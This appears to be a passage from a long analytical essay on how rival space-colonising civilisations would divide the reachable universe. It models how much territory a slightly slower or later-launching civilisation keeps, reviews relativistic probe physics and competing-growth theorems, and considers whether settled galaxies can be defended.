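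Even an overwhelming lead wouldn't shut rivals out unless the leader used it to stop them. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, six hours of the sun's full output is enough to send small probes to every galaxy in reach. A rival left with a thousandth of that output could do the same in about 250 days. The leader would therefore have to block everyone else's launches and prevent its own factions from racing each other. If it could do that permanently, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, created by one side's victory instead of by agreement.

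## How small a speed handicap decides the race

If nobody prevents a race, what a value-seeker keeps depends on how much slower it is than its rival. This section uses geometry to calculate how large a speed penalty it could tolerate, a question Shulman left open. The derivations and figures below are new except where a source is named.

### The slower side's share

Suppose two civilisations start expanding at the same moment from homes a distance *D* apart. Space is static and evenly filled with resources. Probes travel in straight lines, whoever reaches a star first keeps it, and either side can fly through the other's territory. One civilisation's frontier moves slower than the other's by a fraction *ε*.

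Consider a star at a distance *r*, much larger than *D*. Let *θ* be the angle between its direction and the line that runs from the faster side's home through the slower side's home and on into space. The slower side's journey is shorter by *D* cos *θ*, but over that journey it falls behind by *εr*. It gets the star if

*D* cos *θ* > *εr*

The slower side arrives first on a fraction (1 − *εr*/*D*)/2 of a sphere of radius *r* around its home. Near home the fraction is almost exactly half. It shrinks with distance and reaches zero at *r* = *D*/*ε*, where the lag equals the original gap. The slower side therefore gets a ball of radius about *D*/(2*ε*), with its home close to one edge, and the faster side gets everything outside it.

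If the race ends at a radius *R*, averaging over the volume gives

share = 1/2 − 3*εR*/(8*D*) when *ε* is no more than *D*/*R*

share = (*D*/(2*εR*))³ when *ε* is larger

Both formulas give one-eighth at *ε* = *D*/*R*. The share depends only on the ratio *εR*/*D*, which compares how far the slower side has fallen behind by the end with how far apart the two sides began. For Shulman's neighbours, 10 light years apart, and a reachable radius of 15 billion light years, the results are:

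| Speed penalty | Distance behind at the edge | Slower side's share |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion (10⁻¹²) | 0.015 light years | 49.9% |
| One in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰) | 1.5 light years | 44% |
| One in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 15 light years | 3.7% |
| One in a million (10⁻⁶) | 15,000 light years | Almost nothing |

The Eudaimonians can therefore survive Shulman's handicap of a trillionth. They would lose about one part in 1,800 of the reachable universe, though that is still some eight million galaxies on Ord's count. In an endless universe they would keep a ball 10 trillion light years across, so Shulman was too pessimistic in suggesting that the slower side might keep only a sphere billions of light years across.

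A speed penalty of one in a billion could deprive the Eudaimonians of more than nine-tenths of their half. Shulman's extra instruction would impose a penalty of about that size if data made up most of a probe's mass.

Diverting resources at every stop would be far worse. In the earlier example based on Hanson's model, a colony that spent a tenth of its resources on good lives moved about 0.013% slower. If a faster neighbour started 10 light years away, the ball of space the colony reached first would be smaller than our galaxy.

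Rivals that start far apart can tolerate a much larger speed penalty. If they start a billion light years apart, a 1% penalty gives the same ratio as a penalty of one part in ten billion does for the neighbours, so the slower side still gets roughly 44%. The formula is less exact here because *D* is no longer tiny compared with *R*, but the loss is clearly modest.

Factions that launch from the same solar system, by contrast, have almost no initial separation to make up for a speed handicap. If their launch sites are eight light minutes apart, even a handicap of one part in a trillion leaves the slower faction with only a couple of galaxies, because its probes would reach the edge five and a half days late.

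### Starting late

A civilisation that pauses before launching may travel as fast as its rival afterwards. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) argues that all ambitious civilisations would probably meet a very similar practical limit on spacecraft speed, which would largely determine how fast they expand. If both sides move at nearly the speed of light, *c*, and one starts *τ* years late, it is behind by *cτ* at every distance. Its share is then

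share = (1 − *cτ*/*D*)/2

If a rival is 10 light years away and both expand at the speed of light, an agent that pauses for one year before launching gets 45% of the distance between them. A five-year pause leaves it 25%, half of what it could have had without pausing. A ten-year pause leaves it nothing, because the rival's probes arrive just as it is ready to launch. At lower speeds, the frontier's speed replaces *c* in the calculation, so at half the speed of light a ten-year pause would still leave 25%.

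The size of the reachable universe doesn't appear in this formula because a late starter stays the same distance behind and keeps the same fraction of every shell out to the edge. A slower side, however, falls further behind the farther it travels. A head start can also offset a speed penalty. If the slower neighbour's penalty is one in a billion, a five-year head start raises its share from 3.7% to about 19%.

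A civilisation with such a neighbour loses 5% of the reachable universe for each year it spends reflecting before launch. Ord found that cosmic expansion takes galaxies out of reach at one 250-millionth of that rate. The two rates are about equal when the rival is 2.5 billion light years away. A civilisation whose nearest rival is a billion light years away could reflect for a million years and still get 49.95% of the reachable universe.

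Waiting to see what the neighbour does is a poor strategy. If its probes travel at 99% of light speed, the light from their launch arrives only 37 days before they do. A civilisation that launched its own probes as soon as it saw that light would get about 0.5%.

*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) studied what an observing civilisation could still claim after discovering another that is already expanding. It found that one value of the practical speed limit is best for the observer. The static geometry gives a similar result. The volume the observer can reach grows as the cube of the speed limit, but a higher limit also gives the observer less warning. For a near neighbour, the observer's territory is proportional to *v*³(1 − *v*), where *v* is the speed limit as a fraction of light speed, and is greatest when *v* is 0.75.

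Value-seekers with a near neighbour therefore have a strong reason to reflect after launch, using probes that wait for orders. They could also agree on a starting date with the neighbour, but the agreement would be fragile. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* points out that preventing expansion requires everyone to agree, while a single group can start it by launching one fast, self-replicating craft.

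### What changes when space expands

Real space is not static, but the formulas survive better than one might expect if we use comoving distances. These measure distance on a map that stretches along with space, so that distant galaxies stay at nearly fixed positions. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) gives the comoving volume that a frontier fills between its start at *t*₀ and a later time *t*:

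*V* = (4π/3) × [ ∫ *v* d*t*′ / *a*(*t*′) ]³

Here *v* is the speed of the frontier past the galaxies around it, *a* is the size of space relative to today, and the integral runs from *t*₀ to *t*. If two frontiers start together and one is 1% slower, it has covered 1% less distance on the map at every later date, so the same ball divides their territories. Because *a* keeps growing, the integral approaches a limit, which sets the outer edge *R* that static space lacks. A radius of 15 billion light years corresponds to a frontier moving at about 91% of light speed.

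The boundary between two expanding civilisations on this map is a hyperboloid, a smooth bowl-shaped surface. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* derived it from their speeds, separation and starting times.

Assuming that space is static can still mislead. For example, it overstates how much reach is lost to a very long delay, because a year's travel covers a smaller share of the distance between galaxies as space expands. Once cosmic distances have doubled, light crosses only half a comoving light year in a year. The effect is negligible for a ten-year pause but significant for one lasting billions of years.

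It can also understate a speed penalty. The formulas assume that colonists keep up their speed, for example by refuelling, but a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. Near the speed of light, a tiny difference in speed corresponds to a much larger difference in momentum, so the gap in speed widens as the probes slow down. For two probes launched at about 99% of light speed, the fractional gap in speed would be nearly four times as large by the time distances between galaxies had doubled.

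Finally, matter is not spread evenly on small scales. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) puts the distance at which the universe can be treated as uniform at about 0.25 billion light years. For neighbours 10 light years apart, a speed penalty above about one in 50 million leaves the slower side a ball with a smaller radius than that, so what it gets depends on which galaxies are nearby.

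### If neither side can cross the other's territory

Whether the faster side can fly through the slower side's region matters far more than the expansion of space. The results so far assume that it can, and that it can claim the stars beyond. If it has to go around, the slower side does much better.

While the slower frontier moves straight outwards, the faster one advances along the border between them. By Pythagoras' theorem, a fractional speed advantage of *ε* gives it a sideways speed of about √(2*ε*) times its full speed. But the distance it must cover to surround the slower side keeps growing as both expand. The border is therefore a logarithmic spiral, turning towards the slower side by about √(2*ε*) radians each time the distance from home grows by a factor of 2.718. With a penalty of one in a billion, it turns by about 0.03 degrees over the whole race.

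| Speed penalty | Share if rivals can fly through | Share if they must go round |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 3.7% | 49.98% |
| One in a million | Almost nothing | 49% |
| One in 10,000 | Almost nothing | 38% |
| One in 1,000 | Almost nothing | 14% |
| 1% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

In the last case, the faster side completely surrounds the slower one after about four million light years. The colony that diverted a tenth of its resources would now get about 37% of the reachable universe instead of less than a galaxy.

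How often probes have to stop determines which column is closer to the truth. Space is so empty that a probe flying directly to a distant galaxy, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, could probably pass through a rival's region untouched. Colonists that have to refuel every thousand light years couldn't do this if their rivals already held every useful oasis on the way. The slower side can therefore tolerate a penalty about a million times as large if its rivals need its oases to get past.

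### What mathematicians have proved about endless space

Since the 1990s, probability theorists have studied a question close to Shulman's case of an endless universe, where any speed penalty is too much. In *First passage percolation and a model for competing spatial growth* (1997), Häggström and Pemantle introduced what they called a crude model of two bacteria colonies, or two political empires, competing for space.

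The model uses an infinite square grid on which two colonies each start with one point. An occupied point takes over each empty neighbour after a random wait, and a colony with a higher rate has shorter waits on average. A colony never loses a point, so neither can pass through the other. Coexistence means that both colonies keep growing forever.

Either colony can be surrounded early through bad luck, whatever the rates. Häggström and Pemantle proved that if the rates are equal, there is also a positive chance that neither colony is surrounded. For colonies that start side by side, this chance is more than 6.4%. Garet and Marchand, in *Coexistence in two-type first-passage percolation models*, extended the result on coexistence at equal rates to three or more dimensions.

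The case of unequal rates proved much harder to settle. Häggström and Pemantle conjectured that coexistence then has zero probability. In *Absence of mutual unbounded growth for almost all parameter values* (2000), they proved that in two or more dimensions, if one colony's rate is fixed, this is true for all but "at most countably many" values of the other's. Countably many values could be written in a list, even an endless one, so any exceptions make up a negligible share of all possible rates.

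*The pleasures and pains of studying the two-type Richardson model* (Deijfen and Häggström, 2007) explains where this qualification comes from. If the slower colony survives, the combined territory grows only at that colony's pace. So if both colonies survive when the slower one has 90% of the faster one's rate, the faster colony reaches no farther than the 90% pace allows. In the same random history with the slower colony at 91%, the faster colony still reaches no farther, because its rival's improvement doesn't help it. But if the slower colony survives, the whole territory must grow at the 91% pace, so the slower colony surrounds the faster one. In any one random history, then, at most one rate below the faster colony's allows coexistence, which means that only countably many such rates can have a positive chance of coexistence.

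Mathematicians therefore knew that coexistence was impossible for almost every unequal rate but couldn't name a single rate for which it was impossible, as Garet and Marchand note in *First-passage competition with different speeds*. Garet and Marchand proved that on the flat grid one colony ends up with virtually all of the space, meaning that the other's share of a large region shrinks towards zero. Deijfen, Häggström and Bagley (2003), in *A stochastic model for competing growth on R^d*, proved the "countably many" result for continuous space, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the grid. *The two-type Richardson model in the half-plane* (2018) settled the question for every unequal rate when the colonies start on the edge of a half-plane.

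Amir, Elboim and Kozma (2026), in *No coexistence in the two-type Richardson model when one side is stronger*, have announced a proof that coexistence is impossible on the full two-dimensional grid whenever the two rates are unequal. The hard case to rule out was the slower colony almost encircling the faster one, leaving it a narrow, winding tunnel. They show that if the tunnel stays narrow, chance eventually closes it, and if it widens enough, the faster colony escapes and surrounds its rival. Their proof uses an unverified result from OpenAI about the shape of a growing colony, although they say they were already writing a longer proof without it.

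The argument works because the border of a flat territory has just two parts, one for each colony. In real, three-dimensional space, a colony can send out many branches that split and merge. The problem is still open there, and mathematicians have proved only the version with possible exceptions.

These theorems concern growth that never stops, so none of them rules out a large share for a slightly slower coloniser in a finite universe. They also do not give how far the colonies must grow before one surrounds the other. In the spiral geometry above, a speed penalty of one in a billion would eventually be fatal, but only at a distance in light years that takes more than 15,000 digits to write down. Deijfen and Häggström report that the starting distance has no effect on whether coexistence is possible on the endless grid, provided neither colony starts out surrounded. In a finite universe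 with free passage, however, the starting distance largely determines the slower side's share.

Their survey also covers a case that resembles a small group of faster colonists appearing within a slower civilisation's frontier. A colony that starts as a single point in an endless straight wall of a slower colony has a positive chance of growing for ever, but it has no chance if both spread at the same rate.

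### Random variation and steady bias

Shulman expected chance to outweigh a penalty of a trillionth. But over a long enough journey, lucky and unlucky stages partly cancel out, while a steady penalty keeps adding up.

If each of *n* stages has an independent random timing error of *s* years, the typical total error is *s*√*n*. A steady lag of *b* years per stage adds up to *bn*, which exceeds the typical random error after about (*s*/*b*)² stages. On the grid, Amir and colleagues use bounds showing that random variation in travel time grows no faster than roughly the square root of the distance. *Strict Convexity of the Limit Shape* mentions a conjecture that for many such models the variation grows only as the cube root.

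Suppose colonists stop every 1,000 light years and chance adds or subtracts about a year at each stop. If the random errors grow with the square root of the number of stops, they come to about 3,900 years over 15 billion light years. A speed handicap of one in a billion adds 15 years over that distance, which is far less than the random errors. It would still be far less if the errors grew with the cube root and came to about 250 years. A handicap of one in a million adds 15,000 years, and under square-root growth it exceeds the random errors after about a billion light years.

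Chance could therefore save the Eudaimonians from a speed handicap of one billionth, although the calculation that ignores chance gives them only 3.7%. If arrival times at a distant galaxy vary by thousands of years, a side that is 15 years behind on average still gets there first almost half the time. The same variation would make a five-year pause before launch much less harmful. A ten-year pause would remain dangerous, because the neighbour's probes would reach the late starter's home before it had launched anything.

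This works only if luck affects the two sides independently. The uneven spacing of the stars, for example, affects both sides in much the same way when they follow similar routes, so most of its effect cancels out. Accidents to individual probes are more independent. But a coloniser that sends many probes by many routes needs only the fastest to arrive, and its results become more predictable as it sends more probes.

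Probes that fly directly to their target galaxies don't travel in stages, so their errors can't cancel out from one stage to the next. If the probes' launch speeds varied by one part in a million, their arrivals at the edge would spread over about 15,000 years, and a constant speed penalty of one part in a billion would hardly affect who came first. If each side could control its launch speeds to one part in a trillion, the slower side would lose nearly every galaxy that the faster side reaches first in the clockwork calculation.

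## What extra speed costs and how much a race would burn

A coloniser can fly faster by using more resources, so a value-seeker that saves some of them for good lives will usually fly slower than a rival that saves nothing. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculated how much speed civilisations at the limits of technology could get from their resources, assuming they can turn any mass into energy without loss. Nobody knows how to do that, and even fusion releases less than 1% of the energy in its fuel's mass.

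### From mass to speed

Physicists describe very fast travel with the Lorentz factor,

γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

A moving probe's total energy is γ times the energy in its mass at rest, so the launcher has to supply γ − 1 times that rest energy. The factor γ is 1 for a probe standing still, 2 at 87% of light speed and 10 at 99.5%, and it grows without limit as the probe approaches light speed. Going from 98% to 99% of light speed takes about 50% more launch energy.

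Suppose a group makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and burns the rest to launch them. Each kilogram of probe gets the energy of (1 − *f*)/*f* kilograms of fuel. Setting this equal to γ − 1 gives γ = 1/*f*, and therefore

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

A group that turns half its mass into probes reaches 87% of light speed. If it turns only a tenth into probes, it reaches 99.5%, but with a fifth as many.

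Sandberg then asked how a group should divide its energy among probes bound for the whole reachable sphere if it wants the last arrival to come as early as possible. Probes with nearby targets can fly slowly and still arrive with the others, which leaves more energy for the distant ones. If speed rises in proportion to distance and the outermost probes fly at nearly light speed, Sandberg says the group can make 27% of its mass into probes. Sharing the same energy evenly would give every probe a γ of 3.7. These figures appear to be a slip, because his own formula for the total energy gives a fraction of 4/(3π), or about 42%, and an even share of γ ≈ 2.4, which is 91% of light speed. The mass of each probe doesn't affect this result.

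### What saved energy costs in speed

The same formulas show how much speed a value-seeker loses by saving a small fraction *δ* of its launch energy. Sandberg did not take this step. The energy per probe is proportional to γ − 1, so γ falls by *δ*(γ − 1). A small change in γ changes the speed by that amount divided by γ(γ² − 1), as a fraction of the speed. Cancelling γ − 1 gives

speed penalty ≈ *δ*/(γ(γ + 1))

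The table shows the effect of saving 1%. Its last column uses the earlier geometry for neighbours 10 light years apart and assumes the faster side can fly through the slower side's territory.

| γ | Speed | Speed penalty for saving 1% | Radius of the slower side's territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% of light speed | 0.17% | 3,000 light years |
| 2.4 | 91% | 0.13% | 4,000 light years |
| 3.7 | 96.3% | 0.06% | 8,700 light years |
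| 10 | 99.5% | 0.009% | 55,000 light years |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.0001% | 5 million light years |

Extra energy adds less and less speed, but a value-seeker with a near neighbour can still save almost no energy if it wants to keep about 44% of the reachable universe. It can fly at most one part in ten billion slower than its rival, which at a γ of 2.4 means saving less than a billionth of its launch energy. If the rivals start a billion light years apart, either could save about 8%, fly 1% slower and still get roughly 44%.

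These percentages apply only to the launch budget, so the neighbour's position is less dire than it looks. A civilisation that spent its whole home system on the launch would have burned one of perhaps 10^22 stars. The danger is that it has to keep burning resources at every stage of the race.

### Braking, dust and heat

A probe has to stop at its destination, and the fuel for stopping adds to the mass that the launcher must accelerate. With a perfect rocket, whose exhaust is pure light, a probe weighs 3.7 times its payload at a γ of 2 and 20 times at a γ of 10. Less efficient rockets need far more fuel. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, stopping a 30-gram replicator from 99% of light speed takes a probe of 3.2 kilograms with antimatter, 1.3 billion tonnes with fusion, and more than the mass of Jupiter with fission.

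Faster probes need so much more braking fuel that saving launch energy reduces speed by less than the table suggests. If both sides use the fusion rocket in Sandberg's report, the rocket equation implies that saving 1% of launch energy at a γ of 2.4 reduces speed by only 0.02%. That loss is still much too large for close neighbours.

Colonists may be able to brake without fuel. In an interview with MIRI, an AI research institute, Sandberg described a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field pushes against the gas of the target galaxy. He cited a calculation that such a sail could slow a probe from 99% of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. In another design, part of the probe would keep flying ahead and slow the payload by shining a laser back at it.

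Dust also limits a probe's speed. Sandberg assumed that a probe can survive an impact only if the energy released is less than the energy holding its material together, which is about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. By his formula, a 3.4-kilogram probe can survive hitting a 2.5-microgram grain at a γ of 2, and a 34-kilogram probe can survive the same grain at a γ of 11. A richer group can therefore raise this limit by building heavier, better-shielded probes.

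It could also send unshielded spares, but only if the route is fairly free of dangerous dust. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that about 31 probes would have to set out at 99% of light speed for one to reach a distant galaxy. With ten times as much dust, the number would be 31 to the tenth power, or roughly 700 trillion. The antimatter launch would then need about five billion years of the solar swarm's output instead of 2.3 hours. With twenty times as much dust, the probes for a single galaxy would outweigh the sun. Sandberg concludes that a route is usually either safe enough for a few probes or practically impassable for unshielded ones.

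Sandberg told MIRI that dust can be a few million times denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies, which would cut the safe range of an unshielded probe from about 4 billion light years to about 3,000. He thought shields built with atomic precision would solve the problem, though he based this on an informal, unpublished analysis. He also noted that nobody has measured how common the larger grains are. Armstrong and Sandberg suggested that colonists might first need staging posts a few thousand parsecs (around 10,000 light years) from our galaxy.

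Even gas becomes dangerous at these speeds, because it hits the probe as a beam of protons. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) calculates that on a trip to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, gas can damage a quartz surface to a depth of about a tenth of a millimetre, while dust leaves craters in it.

The gas slows a probe very little. According to *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium* (2017), a one-gram craft with a frontal area of one square centimetre would lose about two millionths of its speed on the same trip. This is still two million times the penalty that Shulman expected from an extra instruction. Two sides with identical craft would lose the same amount, but making one side's craft wider by one part in two million would have the same effect as the extra instruction.

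Heating matters more, and *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (Gangwar 2026) concludes the same for large probes. Sandberg calculated that interstellar gas would deliver 46 kilowatts per square metre at a γ of 2, over 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12. A rod one metre long with a cross-section of one square centimetre could go up to a γ of 96, because it meets less gas relative to the surface area that radiates its heat. These limits apply inside galaxies, and the gas between galaxies is far thinner.

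Even if colonists solved all of these problems, the faint radiation left over from the early universe could limit the speed of extremely fast craft, as *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) describes. Sandberg estimates that drag becomes serious at a γ of about 100 million. A probe that held this speed for 15 billion light years would arrive only about 24 seconds after a beam of light.

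### When both sides fly at the limit

If dust or heat limits all probes to the same top speed, fuel beyond what is needed to reach that speed gives the expansion-only agent no further advantage. Suppose no probe can survive above a γ of 12 and both sides have enough energy to reach it. The expansion-only agent may have enough energy for a γ of 20, but its probes wouldn't survive at that speed. The value-seeker can save its own surplus energy without falling behind.

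Between close neighbours, however, the speed limit removes the handicap only if both have the same technology, as Hanson assumed, or if chance outweighs any difference in their limits. If better cooling let the expansion-only agent fly at a γ of 97 instead of 96, it would gain about one part in a million in speed. That would be enough to take nearly everything from a neighbour 10 light years away, provided that it could fly through the neighbour's territory. The same gain would hardly matter against a rival a billion light years away. Heavier shields might give similar gains.

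These limits also apply to Carlsmith's example of an agent that burns a galaxy to travel 1% faster. Above 99% of light speed, no amount of fuel can make a probe 1% faster. At 91%, the increase takes about 9% more launch energy, so it would use up a whole galaxy only if the launch already used nearly twelve. His example is possible at lower speeds or with very heavy probes, but it is a poor guide to what a small, fast probe would need.

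### Racing from the same place

Sandberg also considered two groups that start from the same place at the same time and both want as much of the universe as possible. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group wins everything, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same targets and use its extra energy to make them faster. At a γ of 2.4, a group with 1% more launch energy would reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, about 3,500 years before its rival.

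The poorer group might do better by choosing a few targets and sending faster probes to those. The richer group can do the same if it learns which targets were chosen, so secrecy and unpredictable choices become valuable. Once both sides reach the speed limit, the poorer group can only hope that its probe is luckier. It might launch probes that will probably fail, since it has little to lose. A value-seeker therefore has reason to hide its targets, but also to worry that an expansion-only rival will hide its own.

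A group that expects its technology to improve may gain by waiting. If it can launch now at speed *v*₁ or later at a higher speed *v*₂, the later probe arrives first at a distance *L* when

delay < *L*/*v*₁ − *L*/*v*₂

Near light speed, a ship travelling a billion light years can leave a year later and arrive no later if it is one part in a billion faster. For a star 4 light years away, even an improvement from 50% to 90% of light speed justifies a delay of less than four years. A value-seeker could use the waiting time to think about what it wants without weakening its claim on distant galaxies. But the rule applies to one destination at a time, and gives no reason to wait if a rival might reach the value-seeker's home first.

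Rational groups might therefore all wait until technology stopped improving. The richest group would then win, so poorer groups would have a reason to launch early and in secret.

A poorer group can also overtake a richer one by settling nearby stars first and using their resources for a faster launch. In Sandberg's example, one group holds 80% of a solar system's resources and sends a probe 200 light years at 83% of light speed, arriving after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. If the rival first gathers resources from neighbouring stars, it can arrive after 214 years. Gathering for less than 7 years doesn't provide enough energy, and gathering for more than 40 gives the first group too long a lead.

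This assumes that the rival can use new resources almost immediately. Sandberg cites an estimate of about 40 years to put them to use, which would take all the time available in the example. In a race of two million light years, the same delay would hardly matter. The strategy also depends on the richer group mistakenly leaving the nearby stars alone, since it could have claimed them with faster probes and launched from there itself.

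The best targets are different when rivals come from other parts of the universe. If civilisations appeared at random, with one on average for every cube a billion light years across, the nearest would typically be about 550 million light years away. Sandberg would give priority to galaxies at around that distance, because there are relatively few closer in and rivals will probably have claimed those much farther out. If nobody knows how common civilisations are, he would spread the probes over all distances, with less emphasis on the farthest.

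### How many stages have to burn

Sandberg concludes that powering even a very fast expansion would use a tiny share of the resources within reach. With perfect conversion of mass into energy, one solar system could power the launch of about 54,000 tonnes of probes towards each of 10^22 stars at a γ of 3.7. (His text gives a tenth of this, but his formula gives the larger figure.) If colonists got only 1% of the energy out of the mass they burned, the same launch would take about 73 solar systems, still a tiny share of those within reach.

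Hanson's picture of burning the commons suggests much more waste, because his colonists make many short hops and can burn resources for speed at each stop. But his model doesn't estimate what fraction of the universe they would use up. If colonists took all of a star's light for 50 years before launching, and the star shone for ten billion years, they would use only one part in 200 million of its light. To burn much more, they would have to consume the star itself, perhaps by feeding it to small black holes that turn matter into radiation, and nobody knows how quickly they could do that.

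Armstrong and Sandberg argue that two or three stages are enough to reach every accessible star, and that zigzagging between nearby stars in many short hops wastes time. Cosmic expansion slows a coasting probe, so occasional stops to refuel can help. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could go 86% farther with one stop every billion years, and 90% farther if it refuelled continuously. Colonists could therefore get nearly the full benefit with a few dozen generations, whereas stopping every thousand light years would take millions. Each stop would need only enough energy to relaunch one probe and its spares.

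If the first wave is fast enough, colonists have little reason, even in a race, to burn the galaxies they have just won to launch a faster second wave. Sandberg's waiting rule roughly indicates when a second wave would be worthwhile. Suppose colonists need 100,000 years to settle a galaxy and turn it into fuel. If the first wave flies at 91% of light speed, a second wave at 99.5% overtakes it within about a million light years. If the first wave already flies at a γ of 96, even a beam of light that left 100,000 years later would need 1.8 billion light years to catch up.

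The first launch need not use much territory either. In Sandberg's model, the energy needed grows in proportion to γ, and so does the volume colonists must harvest for it, but the radius of that volume grows only as the cube root. Raising γ from 2 to 100 million requires a region 464 times as wide. He leaves out the extra mass for shielding and braking, so the real increase would be larger.

### Burning fuel on the way

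One argument that the waste would be much greater starts from the fact that Armstrong and Sandberg's probes are idle during their long flight. A probe could instead gather matter from the space around it, build copies of itself and keep improving its design as it flew. A single probe might become a swarm wide enough to settle a whole galaxy on arrival.

An inert probe has to stop and spread from star to star, which takes tens of thousands of years. Suppose it leaves 10,000 years before a swarm that flies at the same speed. When the swarm arrives, the probe's colonists have spread only about 10,000 light years. They hold about 4% of the disc in a galaxy 100,000 light years across, and the swarm takes most of the rest.

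The swarm's members would compete to be first. To speed up, they would have to throw backwards much of the matter they gathered, leaving it moving so fast that later arrivals would find it hard to use. If every coloniser followed its own incentives, most of the accessible universe could end up as rocket exhaust, with the rockets' occupants living only long enough to make the rockets faster. This would be a disaster for value-seekers whether or not they kept up.

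The argument depends on whether a probe can gather useful fuel without slowing down. Matter in space is nearly at rest, so the probe has to accelerate whatever it collects to its own speed. There is also very little to collect. At today's average density of ordinary matter, a one-square-kilometre scoop would collect about 4 tonnes over a billion light years. Sandberg told MIRI that, by most calculations, the Bussard ramjet, a proposed spacecraft that burns gas collected in flight, would not work without a very effective scoop and reactor.

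Stars and galaxies contain much more fuel, but reaching them means leaving the straight path. A probe travelling at 99.9% of light speed loses to one at 99% if detours make its journey just 1% longer. Supporters of the argument reply that a swarm could keep its average speed high by rarely coming to a full stop. That may be true, but the swarm would then pass most galaxies without burning them. The prediction that most resources would end up as exhaust therefore depends on collectors far better than anyone has shown to be possible.

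### Buying more chances

Even at the speed limit, colonisers can use more resources by sending more craft. Sandberg estimates that little would be wasted, but he makes an exception for this case. Extra probes can provide more chances of winning, or they might fight for a resource-rich site on arrival.

In a simple model of such a race, two value-seekers each hold half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total resources they burn competing for it. If one burns a quarter of a galaxy's resources, the other's best response is to burn the same amount, so together they burn half a galaxy. Each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy, whereas dividing the second galaxy peacefully would have left each with a whole one.

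An expansion-only rival would use its entire half. The value-seeker's best reply is to use about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy. It finishes with 0.59 of a galaxy, less than it would have against another value-seeker.

The waste depends greatly on how much is still unclaimed. If two value-seekers with one galaxy between them compete for a hundred more, they burn everything they have, but this is only about 1% of the total. If they expand in stages that each double their territory, they burn half the value of every new prize. After many stages, half of everything they have claimed is gone. A few long hops could therefore waste much less than many short ones, even if speed no longer mattered.

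Shulman argued that nobody who wants to use the last oases would burn them. The model gives the same result, but competitors may still burn older holdings to win those oases. Two value-seekers would burn resources worth half the last prize. If an expansion-only rival was ready to burn half a galaxy for a prize worth a tenth of one, a value-seeker would do better to let the rival have it. The value-seeker can stop burning resources near the end, as Shulman expected, but it may have to give up some territory to do so.

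Sandberg also warns that colonists could waste a galaxy's resources by using them too early out of fear of attack, as well as by burning them as fuel. He cites an argument that civilisations could get up to 10^30 times as much use from their resources by saving them for the far future. He thinks colonists would therefore need good ground rules before distance cut them off from each other.

Extra probes win territory only when arriving first depends on luck or when latecomers can take an oasis by force. If probes are reliable and the first arrival can hold what it finds, sending a thousand more to the same star is useless, even for an agent that doesn't care how many resources it burns.

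## Whether settled territory can be held

Sending more probes to an occupied star makes sense if latecomers can take it by force. Shulman, Hanson and Sandberg all assume that they usually can't. If that is right, a value-seeker that has won an oasis can stop competing and turn nearly everything there into good lives. If it is wrong, arriving first gives it little protection, and it must keep arming for as long as it wants to use the place. The resources it puts into weapons can't support good lives, whereas an expansion-only rival loses nothing it values by arming.

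The question is therefore whether space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory costs much less than taking it.

### Attacking a galaxy from outside

The most detailed argument that settled territory can be held comes from a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Wiblin presented the argument in *War in space* for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations that each control a whole galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. Their galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, like ours and Andromeda, and nothing travels faster than light. That distance is very short by intergalactic standards, which helps the attacker.

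The attacker's first weapon is the laser. Swarms of collectors around many stars, all firing at one spot, might deliver 10^35 watts, on the order of 1% of a large galaxy's starlight. Breaking up the Earth takes about 10^32 joules, so the beam would do it in about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says microseconds, which doesn't fit his own figures.) The defender would get no warning, because no signal can outrun the beam. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker has to aim at where the target will be. Stars and planets are easy to hit because their orbits are predictable, but a habitat that has changed course even slightly could be almost anywhere.

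The second weapon is a projectile travelling at nearly the speed of light. At 90% of light speed, each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT. The projectile can detect targets as it approaches and steer towards them, so moving the habitats doesn't protect them. However, the light from its launch arrives some 280,000 years before it does, or 25,000 years if it flies at 99% of light speed. Even if the defender misses the launch, a sensor 1,000 light years out could give 111 years' warning of the slower projectile. The defender can then deflect the projectile without destroying it. A laser can blind its sensors and boil off some of its surface, which pushes it sideways. Space is so empty that a projectile knocked off course will probably never hit anything.

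Invasion ships are the third weapon, and the only one that can take territory as well as destroy it. They have to slow down, usually by burning fuel. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge, who points out that a braking ship aims its exhaust at the people it is attacking. He expects a large fleet to take thousands of years to stop and to be visible throughout. A magnetic sail can slow a ship without fuel, but friction with the surrounding gas still makes it glow. Invaders who survived the approach would face a civilisation with all its industry close at hand, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

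In Millidge's account, a defender prepares by taking its stars apart and spreading the hydrogen among billions of habitats on changing orbits. Each habitat carries enough fuel for billions of years. Sensors monitor the space around the galaxy, clouds of dust damage incoming projectiles and light them up, and hidden weapons are ready to retaliate. Wiblin concludes that each galaxy would probably end up belonging to whoever colonised it first.

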